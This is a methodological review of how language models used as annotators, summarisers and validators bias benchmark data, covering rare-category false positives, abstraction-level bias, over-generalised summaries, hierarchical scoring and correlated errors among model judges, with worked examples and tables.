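Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found an early case of models over-applying rare categories. They had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. The models applied most of the codes more often than trained sociologists did.

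Rare codes are especially prone to false positives because most answers don't warrant them, which leaves many chances to apply them wrongly. If a code belongs on 2% of answers, and a model finds 90% of those but also marks 5% of the rest, it will mark 6.7% of all answers, and nearly three-quarters of those marks will be wrong.

The models' errors also differed between codes. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but in GPT-3.5's coding the ratio was about 3. The model must have had different error rates for the two codes, because equal rates would have added similar numbers of false positives to both counts and moved the ratio towards 1.

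Errors like these do more harm than random ones. Suppose 10% of refugees' answers and 5% of hosts' answers express a certain hope, and a model correctly marks 90% of them in each group. If it also wrongly marks 5% of the other answers in both groups, it will mark 13.5% of all refugees' answers and 9.3% of all hosts' answers. The gap is a little too small, but the order is right. If it instead wrongly marks 2% of refugees' other answers and 8% of hosts', the totals will be 10.8% and 12.1%, and the order is reversed. Collecting more interviews would make this wrong result look more certain. With equal numbers of answers from each group, the model is about 95% accurate in both examples.

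Something similar happened with the real interviews, where low educational ambitions were significantly more common among refugees than among hosts in the sociologists' coding, but not in GPT-3.5's. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that annotation errors can distort later analysis even when agreement is high. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a formal result by Ludwig and colleagues showing that if errors are correlated with the variables under study, estimates can stay biased no matter how small the average error is.

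The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are long out of date. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) reached the same conclusion in the journal version of their study. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, tested newer models, including GPT-4o, on medical students' questions to a simulated patient. Eight of the twelve codes each made up less than 3% of the data, and GPT-4o's kappa was below 0.20 on five of them. The models often mistook questions that tested an idea about the disease, such as whether the pain gets worse on the stairs, for more ordinary questions. Small classifiers trained on human labels did better on the common codes but at first scored 0 or close to it on several rare ones. Giving the rare codes more weight in training improved the scores on some of them.

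### Where models match or outperform people

Models sometimes come closer to an expert's labels than other human annotators do. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) studied how speakers express opinions in TED talks. After a semester of training, 24 linguistics students labelled sentences as expressing feelings, judgments of people or assessments of things. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences as a reference. The team then compared three prompts and used the best one with three models.

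They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Agreement with the senior researcher (alpha) | Feelings | Judgments of people | Assessments of things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Models (range of three) | 0.37–0.47 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.30–0.33 |

Every model did better than the students in every category. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that a carefully designed pipeline can perform comparably to a senior researcher, but an alpha of at most 0.47 only weakly supports this. They also consider both the human and the model labels too unreliable to train classifiers. The comparison may favour the models, because the students' figures measure agreement among three people, and the models' figures between only two annotators. None of the students was a native English speaker, and the pairs did not discuss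 their disagreements.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, ran a fairer test, in which an independent expert compared pairs of human and model code sets without knowing which was which. Three trained people and five models had applied a scheme of 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI tool. The Jaccard overlap was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would usually count against the models. But the expert preferred the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

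The overall split was even, but the codes differed widely. When only the models or only people had applied "inquiry and deep questions", the expert endorsed 65% of the models' uses and 23% of people's. The expert favoured the models in this way on 12 codes and clearly favoured people on 15. These results rest on one expert's opinion and a median of 18 disputed cases per code. Pooling the models would still have missed 32% of the codes that people assigned, because no model had assigned them.

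Some apparent omissions by models are human mistakes. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) attributes 74% of a model's missed codes in one dataset to human coders departing from the code's definition. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports correcting some of its reference labels after a study of a model's errors, and notes that tired coders can miss relevant parts of long passages.

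### Which tasks suit models

Models did best where the text usually states the cue and worst where a reader has to infer it. The studies in this table use different measures, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study and measure | Cue usually stated | Cue usually implied |
|---|---|---|
| Goodall and colleagues, F1 of the best models | Ritual function, dancing, singing: above 0.60 | Discomfort, arousal, ritual form: below 0.30 |
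| Imamovic and colleagues, share of cases found | Feelings: 84–90% | Judgments of people: 16–22% |
| Liu and colleagues, overlap with human coders | Grading: 0.63 | Need for professional development: 0.03 |

The form of the task also affects how well models annotate. In the ritual study, the odds of detecting a feature that was present were 90% lower when the model had to choose among several options or levels than when it answered yes or no. Models also do better with fixed categories than with ones they devise themselves. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites work by Jennings and colleagues in which GPT-4o applied a human codebook with 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 devised its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones, and the researchers judged 42% unreasonable.

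Rarity makes a category harder to label, but common categories can be hard too. In a second dataset that Li and colleagues used, the most frequent question type had a kappa of at most 0.44, apparently because it was close in meaning to several other types.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with and how hard the text is. The linguistics students agreed poorly even with one another, while the people who coded rituals were experts. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), human coders did very well on difficult sentences with abstract or nuanced language but tended to overcomplicate simple ones, where the models were more consistent.

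## The level of generality at which models describe and label

Two annotators can notice the same cue and still label it differently because one prefers broader terms. Suppose a patient writes that she stopped going to a clinic after the staff ignored her pain. One annotator labels the comment "distrust" and another "distrust after mistreatment at a clinic". Both are right, but the labels differ in abstraction level, which is how general or specific a description or label is. If a generator regularly chooses a different level from the one people would choose, the benchmark has an abstraction-level bias.

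### The level people usually choose

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, the psychologists Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) defined a category's level of abstraction by how much it includes. Furniture includes chairs, and chairs include kitchen chairs, so furniture is the most abstract of the three. They argued that people rely mainly on one level, the basic level, which usually lies between the broadest and narrowest names.

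Rosch and colleagues' explanation uses cue validity, the probability that a thing with a certain attribute belongs to a certain category. Feathers have high cue validity for "bird" because nearly everything with feathers is a bird. A category's total cue validity is the sum over all its attributes. The total is low for "furniture", whose members have little in common, and for "kitchen chair", which shares most of its attributes with other chairs. It is highest for "chair", whose members share many attributes that other things lack. To test this, they had 200 students list the attributes of things named at each level, and found that basic-level categories were the broadest ones whose members had many attributes in common.

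People also prefer this level when they name things. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) describes an experiment by Rosch's team in which people wrote down names for pictures and mostly chose words like "table", rarely "furniture" or "coffee table".

Experts often use more specific names. Tanaka and Taylor studied 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, each with at least ten years' experience. Within their own field, they used specific names such as "robin" as often as basic ones such as "bird". They could also list almost as many new attributes for a particular breed or species as for dogs or birds in general, which they couldn't do in the other group's field. The natural level for a label therefore depends partly on who is labelling, and a benchmark labelled by crowdworkers may differ in level from one labelled by specialists even if every label is correct.

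### How a benchmark fixes a level

A benchmark builder chooses a level of generality by writing the list of permitted labels. If the list for customer messages includes "delivery problem" but nothing narrower, an annotator can't record that the courier left the parcel with the wrong neighbour. Reference summaries and descriptions of intent also fix a level, though less visibly. "The customer wants help with an order" and "the customer wants to change the address before the parcel ships" can describe the same conversation.

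When a generator writes these labels and descriptions, its tendencies determine how general they are. A reviewer who checks only whether each label is correct will approve "distrust" every time, although a clinic that wants to know why its patients stay away would learn little from it. But labels that are too specific split similar cases into categories of one or two items each, which are too small to show how well a model handles any of them.

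### How models name and group things

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether models that accept images share the human preference for the basic level. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, 28,250 images from 565 basic-level categories and asked for the main subject "in minimal words". Llama's description contained the basic-level word for 60% of the images and Molmo's for 52%. When the models were prompted to answer as an expert on the object, the figures fell to 54% and 49%, which resembles the shift in human experts.

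This is weaker evidence of a human-like preference than it first appears. Sawyer and colleagues searched each response for the basic-level word, so "kitchen chair" would count as "chair", but a synonym would count as a failure. Responses without a match could be broader, narrower or wrong. The expert prompt also made the models name a type of expert and claim to be one before describing the image, all within 30 tokens, so some responses may have ended before naming the object. When the prompt did not ask for minimal words, the models wrote long descriptions that mixed levels, such as "passenger plane" and "plane", and showed no clear preference.

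Below the basic level, models and people give different examples. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and fir trees, and gave eight models the same task. They compared the five examples that came most readily to people with each model's top five. The best model matched 24% of them. Two groups of Italians would not have matched perfectly either, but some of the models' examples were things that don't exist. One model, for instance, gave the Italian for "Douglas fir" and then invented a "white Scotch fir". Between 18% and 47% of the models' examples never appeared in a large collection of Italian text.

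The models were sometimes more specific than people. Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real types of orchid, while people named 5. A generator that labels plants could easily use more specific labels than most human annotators would.

Pedrotti and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, giving each model up to ten human examples and having it choose their category. The models chose the right basic-level category 84–98% of the time from 187 options. With broad categories, such as "plant" or "vehicle", they chose correctly only 38–64% of the time, even though there were just 12 options. This may be partly because the name of an example often contains the basic-level word, as "Christmas tree" contains "tree". Still, the result doesn't fit the idea that models default to the broadest term.

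*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) seems to support that idea most directly. It compares the embeddings of more than 40 models with 34 categories into which psychologists had sorted 1,049 items in the 1970s. Grouping the items by their embeddings roughly recovered the human categories, with an average agreement of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The embeddings were much worse at reflecting how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

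Shani and colleagues then measured how efficiently each grouping compresses the items. Their score adds together two costs. The first is complexity, the number of bits of information that a group label gives about which item it refers to:

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

Here N is the number of items and n is the size of each group. Eight animals in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and the same animals in four pairs have a complexity of 3 − 1 = 2 bits, so smaller groups mean higher complexity. Distortion, the second quantity, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and it is larger when a group contains dissimilar items. The total of complexity and distortion was lower for the models' groupings than for the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people preserve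 nuance.

However, the method favours the models. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which looks for groups with small distances to their centres, and the second cost measures those same distances. The human categories, which date from the 1970s, weren't formed to minimise distances between embeddings, so they would probably score worse even if models and people preferred the same level. To measure agreement between the two, the researchers set the number of groups equal to the number of human categories, so that test couldn't show whether a model prefers fewer, broader categories. Embeddings also may not predict the labels a model writes, so studies of written labels are more directly relevant to benchmarks.

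### Coding interviews without a fixed list

In open-ended coding, a researcher reads an interview and writes a short label, or code, for each relevant passage, then groups the codes into themes. Nobody supplies the labels in advance, so annotators have to choose how general to make them.

In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) had Mistral 7B, a small open model, code Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s. On the same 291 passages, the model produced 10 themes and a human analyst produced 19. The model's themes averaged 46.7 codes, compared with 20.8 for the analyst's. The model's largest theme held 148 codes, about 32% of the codes it assigned, while the analyst's largest held 54, or about 14%.

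The workflow may have caused much of this difference. The model drafted its first themes from a random batch of 12 codes, then took the remaining codes one at a time and assigned each to an existing theme or set it aside. It considered new themes only after it had set aside 20 codes, and it was instructed to add one only for a pattern that the existing themes didn't cover. Jeldtoft and Yousef suggest that this favoured the earliest themes. The human analyst could consider the whole set of interviews while forming themes. The same model might have produced more themes under a different procedure, and another analyst might have produced fewer than 19.

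The number of codes in a theme also doesn't determine how general its name is. One of the model's themes had a fairly specific name, "Struggles in Education", but included unrelated codes such as "economic hardship" and "limited access to child healthcare". Someone who looked only at the theme names would miss the mismatch.

The individual codes also varied in how general they were. One woman described earning 10 kroner an hour at a brewery until a collective agreement raised her pay by 2 kroner. The model coded this as "work history", "economic change" and "positive life experience", which could describe events in many people's lives. It coded a passage about maternity leave much more specifically, as "no formal parental leave".

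In another study, *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) had four experts compare human and model codes for 24 passages from interviews about software engineers' well-being. The experts, who didn't know which codes came from a model, chose the model's in 58 of 95 judgments (61%). They described some of the human codes as too broad or generic, whereas they criticised some of the model's codes as too specific or fragmented and others as vague.

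A broad code can leave out the speaker's opinion of the topic. Asked how the company promotes diversity, equity and inclusion, an engineer answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder wrote "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other wrote "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The first code would apply equally to an employee who admired the company's efforts. The second is probably the model's, because the prompt had asked the model for codes containing verbs ending in "-ing".

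The prompt had also asked for specific codes, which may explain why the model's codes were often narrower. The 61% is also uncertain, because the 95 judgments covered only 24 passages and the experts differed widely. One expert chose the model's codes in 20 of 23 judgments, and another in 10 of 24. A majority preferred the model's codes on 12 passages and the human codes on 6, with 6 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. Martinez Montes and colleagues add that the models' polished wording may have influenced the experts.

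In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, people also chose the broader level for one of the simple sentences, which was about asking a voice assistant about the weather. The reference code was "weather", and the models wrote codes such as "weather forecast", while the human experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". The experts' codes describe the kind of activity, which could be more useful to someone studying voice assistants than to someone studying weather.

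The models had a clear advantage over the three experts in matching the reference. Five of the six models had trained on 900 examples with reference codes, and the sixth had five examples in its prompt. The experts coded their sentences without seeing any reference codes. The examples gave the models information about the expected level of generality that the experts lacked. One expert's codes were further from the reference than the models' codes but were rated higher than the reference, so distance from the reference was a poor measure of quality here.

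### When summaries broaden a claim

A summary can also be more general than its source by dropping the conditions under which a finding holds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion: an unquantified claim about a whole category of people or things, a result stated in the present tense, or a recommendation.

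For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a general claim about safety.

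The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion. Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
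| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstracts, none of the three Claude versions differed significantly from the original texts. Claude 2 narrowed a broad claim in 13 of 200 cases and broadened a narrow one in 10.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of summaries of 100 full medical articles, experts drew broad conclusions less often than models did. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion (the number of summaries with one divided by the number without) were 4.85 times as high for versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek as for specialists writing for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

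These figures include small changes that many readers would accept as a matter of style, such as "did not increase" becoming "does not increase". Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether other evidence justified the broader claims. All ten models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

If a benchmark used such a summary as its reference answer, a model that correctly limited the finding to 26 weeks could lose points for not matching it. Lowering the temperature might help, since the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. But using the same setting to generate questions will also make them less varied.

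The direction of abstraction-level bias depends on the task and the prompt. When summarising medical research, models wrote broader claims than specialists did, but they wrote narrower codes than people did for a sentence about the weather. Telling every generator to be more specific would therefore make some labels too narrow.

### How scoring punishes a correct answer

A difference in level of generality matters most when a benchmark compares answers with a single reference label. If a picture shows a beagle, the reference label is "animal" and the tested model answers "beagle", exact match gives the answer 0, the same score as an unrelated answer such as "teapot".

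Hierarchical scoring gives partial credit by comparing each label together with all the broader categories above it. "Beagle" becomes the set {animal, dog, beagle}, and "animal" is just {animal}. The scores are then:

hierarchical precision = categories in both sets / categories in the answer's set = 1/3

hierarchical recall = categories in both sets / categories in the reference's set = 1/1 = 1

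If the reference is "animal" and the answer is "beagle", precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. If the reference is "beagle" and the answer is "animal", precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, and F1 is again 0.5. F1 therefore can't distinguish an answer that is more specific than the reference from one that is more general, although precision and recall can.

The next table adds two more answers for the same picture.

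| Reference label | Answer | Exact match | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | beagle | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| beagle | animal | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| dog | beagle | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| beagle | poodle | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

"Poodle" is wrong, but it scores higher than the correct answers in the first two rows because hierarchical F1 measures how close two labels are in the tree, not whether the answer is true. The scores also depend on how the builder draws the tree. If every picture in the benchmark shows an animal, a match on "animal" carries no information, and a builder might reasonably leave "animal" out of the tree.

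Partial credit doesn't remove the advantage of sharing the generator's usual level of generality. Suppose a generator labels 100 pictures of various dogs, all as "dog". System A answers "dog" for 90 and mistakes the other 10 for cats. System B recognises every animal, answering "dog" for 50 and giving the correct breed for the other 50.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are true | 90% | 100% |
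| Exact match, reference "dog" | 90% | 50% |
| Average hierarchical F1, reference "dog" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Exact match, reference is the breed | 0% | 50% |
| Average hierarchical F1, reference is the breed | 0.76 | 0.90 |

When the reference label is "dog", the less accurate system wins under both scoring methods, but the same answers put System B ahead when the reference labels are breeds. A ranking like this partly measures whether a system answers at the level of generality the generator chose. The more closely a system's labelling resembles the generator's, the more it gains, even if it is worse at recognising animals.

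### Stating, recording and comparing levels

The simplest remedy is to state the required level of generality in the guidelines, with examples of labels that are too broad and too narrow. The tested model needs the same information. If a question asks "What breed is this?", "dog" can fairly be marked wrong, but if it asks "What is this?", both "dog" and the correct breed should be accepted.

Examples may help more than a general instruction. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, adding one example to the prompt made the codes of five of the six models more similar to the reference codes. The example may have taught the models the expected length and style as well as the level of generality. The request to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common for most of the models that received it, so a benchmark builder should test any instruction on a sample of items before relying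 on it.

Recording a label at several levels makes scoring fairer because the builder can report how often a model is right at each level. The record for a picture might contain "animal", "dog" and "beagle", for example. Some items don't support the narrowest label. A patient who writes only "I don't go to that clinic any more" may distrust the clinic, but the sentence doesn't show that the clinic mistreated them. The record should stop at the level the text supports, so that a model doesn't get credit for inventing a specific reason.

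These records also allow the builder to credit compatible answers, meaning true answers at a different level from the main reference label. A single label is often not enough. If the record contains only "dog", the scorer can't tell whether "beagle" or "poodle" is correct, and accepting both would reward guessing. If broader answers get full credit, a model could score 100% by answering "animal" every time. A builder can prevent this by requiring a minimum level, such as "dog", and accepting more specific answers only if they match the record.

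To test whether a generator has an abstraction-level bias, the builder can have people label a sample of the same items and compare the depth of the two sets of labels in the tree. The people should work without seeing the model's labels, which might shift their own towards the same level. Suppose the model and a person label 100 items. Their labels match on 50 and conflict on 10. On the other 40, the labels are compatible, but the model's is one level broader on 30 and one level narrower on 10. Across the 90 items without a conflict, the model's labels are on average (30 − 10) / 90 = 0.22 levels broader.

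Reporting the 30 and the 10 as well as the average is better, because a split of 20 and 20 would have given an average difference of zero even though the two annotators chose different levels on 40 items. Leaving out the conflicting labels keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as differences in level.

The same depth in a tree may also be more specific in some branches than in others. In Rosch and colleagues' word lists, "bird" is at the same level as "furniture", with "cardinal" and "chair" one level below. But people use "bird" to name a picture much as they use "chair", so the middle level of the tree is the basic level for furniture and too specific for birds. Comparing depth separately for each branch avoids treating these levels as equivalent.

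Many benchmarks have labels that don't form a tree, especially when annotators write their own. For these, the effective number of labels, calculated the same way as the effective number of ideas, is a rough substitute. The complexity measure used by Shani and colleagues is the base-2 logarithm of this number. If the number is lower for the model than for people, the model's labels may be broader, but the model could also have ignored rare categories, so someone still has to read a sample of the comments to see which happened. The builder should do this before adjudication, because adjudicators who can choose only from coarse labels can't restore the distinctions those labels leave out.

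## What happens when a language model checks the data

Another model usually filters the items in a model-written benchmark before a person reviews them. This removes many faulty items with little effort, but it can also make the benchmark narrower, because the filtering model tends to reject good items that are difficult or unfamiliar to it.

### Common ways of filtering

Most builders generate more items than they need and drop the ones that fail a series of checks. *pdfQA* (2026), a set of questions about PDF documents, used quality filters that removed 20.4% of the generated items. The team then gave GPT-4o mini each document and dropped every question the model could fully answer, as too easy. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), a test of research assistants, used much stricter filters, and only 3,407 of its initial 30,000 pieces of evidence (about 11%) passed them all.

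*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) describes a check for unanswerable questions. A validator receives the question and the documents that should contain the answer. If it can't find the recorded answer, the builder rejects the item, because the question may be ambiguous, the answer wrong or the evidence incomplete.

Consensus filtering keeps an item only if several models agree on its label. *ExpGuard* (2026), a content-moderation dataset covering finance, healthcare and law, required at least two of three models to choose the same category of harm. All three agreed on 64.3% of 26,460 items and two agreed on another 30.9%, so the filter removed only 4.8%.

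A validator can also score items against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell early that an AI agent is heading for misconduct. It used GPT-4o to rate how innocent each step of a scenario looked and how closely the step served the agent's hidden goal.

### What filters catch and what they waste

Filters like these are good at finding malformed questions, missing evidence and answers that the source doesn't support. For *RARE* (2026), a test of document search, eight researchers judged 480 items, half of which two model filters had kept and half of which they had rejected.

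| Filter | Rejected items that people also rejected | Kept items that people would have rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | 69 of 120 (57.5%) | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Logic of the question | 61 of 120 (50.8%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) |

The filters let few bad items through, but almost half of the items they rejected were fine. *RARE* also reports that the filters caught 84–90% of the bad items, but this figure is less informative because it depends on the even split between kept and rejected items. With the error rates in the first row, a filter that rejected only a fifth of all items would catch about 68% of the bad ones.

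Other model filters were similarly strict. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), two people each accepted at least 88% of the items that a model filter had kept, and the filter generally kept no more items than people did. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a filter meant to remove ambiguous questions missed few of them but also discarded some clear ones.

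The builders usually defend this by saying that losing a good question does less harm than keeping a bad one. That is reasonable if the lost questions resemble the ones that remain, but if they differ, the filter changes what the benchmark measures.

### Which good items go missing

Suppose a benchmark starts with 1,000 valid questions, of which 800 are plain and 200 depend on a subtle cue. A validator that solves 95% of the plain questions and 50% of the subtle ones, and keeps only those it solves, will keep 760 plain and 100 subtle questions. The subtle share falls from 20% to about 12%. If a second validator with the same success rates must also solve each question, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 722 plain and 50 subtle questions remain, and the subtle share falls to about 6%. Requiring more models to agree makes the labels more reliable but biases the selection further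 against subtle questions.

To check its results, *Synthesis by Design* (2025) counted a generated question as correct if Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o answered it correctly. In this subset, accuracy fell as the number of reasoning steps increased, much as it did in the full set, which lends some support to that finding. But the subset excluded any valid question that both models got wrong.

A model's check can also remove questions with unfamiliar answers. The filters in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which seem to have been for training questions rather than a benchmark, dropped a question if a model preferred a common alternative to the recorded answer. This catches mistakes in the answer key, but it would also drop a question whose correct answer is less well known than a popular misconception. Such a question could be very useful in a test.

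*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that detect false statements in chatbot answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 marked each claim in 6,448 answers as correct or incorrect, and the team kept only the 4,873 answers on which the two models agreed about every claim. At first the annotators could also mark a claim as neutral if it was ambiguous or irrelevant to the question. That option caused most of their disagreements, so the team dropped it and relied on this consensus filter to remove ambiguous claims. A method that does well on the benchmark could therefore still do badly on claims that are hard to judge.

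The filter also favoured short answers. Discarded answers had about 8.5 claims each and surviving ones 4.3, based on totals of about 34,100 claims before filtering and 20,751 after. Part of this difference arises because longer answers contain more claims on which the models can disagree. If the models disagree on 4% of claims, an answer with four claims has an 85% chance of surviving and one with nine claims has a 69% chance.

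Difficulty filters do the opposite and remove questions that models can solve, as the one for pdfQA did. But a model can fail a question either because the question is hard or because it is broken. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, four models answered 2,200 generated questions. The 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly went to manual review. All four models had failed 147 of these, and only a person could tell which of those were worth keeping.

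### What the COPA study found

Validators and generators are both least reliable on questions near the limit of their ability. Roemmele and Gordon (2024) studied this in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* using COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning. Each item gives a premise and asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect. For example, if the premise is that a girl received a trophy, winning a spelling bee is a more plausible cause than making a new friend.

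Each of 11 open models wrote about 1,000 new items, working from three examples at a time. Nearly all the output had the right format. An expert then checked 300 items from each model, and two crowdworkers answered the ones the expert approved. An item counted as valid only if all three people agreed with the model's intended answer. The share of valid items ranged from 10% for the smaller BLOOM model to 46% for the largest Llama 2. In one rejected item, someone opens an envelope, and the intended answer is that finding $1,000 inside is more plausible than finding nothing.

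Models that did better on the original COPA wrote more valid items, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This doesn't prove that being able to solve a task enables a model to write valid items for it, since stronger models tend to be better at both. Being able to solve the task was clearly not enough, because the largest Llama 2 answered 97.6% of the original questions correctly but more than half of the items it wrote were invalid.

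Having a model answer its own questions would not have solved the problem. The largest Llama 2 picked its intended answer on 86% of its items, but people accepted only 46%. Even if every valid item passed this self-check, almost half of the items that passed would be invalid. With two options per item, random guessing would also pass half of the items.

These models all date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are little evidence of how well a model would write COPA items today. The problem may now occur in harder subjects instead, where current models' answers are unreliable.

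### When validators make the same mistakes

A second validator helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two validators accepts 10% of the bad items. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the bad items. If the mistakes have a correlation ρ and each validator misses a share p, the rate is

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.6, the share of bad items that get through is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4%, more than six times the 1% that get through with zero correlation.

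A correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies made little difference to the correlation.

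Earlier work had found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

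Errors in the answer key might explain some of these shared mistakes. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and count as making the same mistake. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. But benchmark builders should still worry about a validator that picks the same tempting wrong option as the generator.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer from 100 people who had already judged it.

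The design effect formula for repetitive items also applies to judges whose errors are correlated. The average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The people who judged the same items were equivalent to 5.8.

A builder who kept only the items on which all nine models agreed would have kept 319 of the 1,000, and most people rejected the label on 29 of those (9%). Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong label. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so some of the 29 may be close calls rather than clear errors.

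More complex ways of combining the votes gained little. In Kohli's study, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods had access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues discounted agreement between judges that tend to err together, but this was never more precise than a simple majority vote on eight factuality datasets. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of a set of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

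Mixing strong and weak models adds independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models alone and 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together.

### Validators' preference for familiar answers and formats

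Shared mistakes also make validators lenient towards similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5 72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate when the same questions were multiple-choice (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For the same reason, a validator will probably approve some wrong answers in a similar generator's answer key.

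Validators can also favour a style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and bullet points. The bias score, the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73–97% of the time. The evidence that models favour their own family's text was more mixed. Judges did not consistently prefer their own family on the pairs that compared Gemini's answers with Claude's.

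The most effective remedy in that study was to have the model reason step by step, score both responses against a rubric, and repeat the comparison with the order reversed. If the two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a tie. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not significant, and the best result for any model was 71% agreement.

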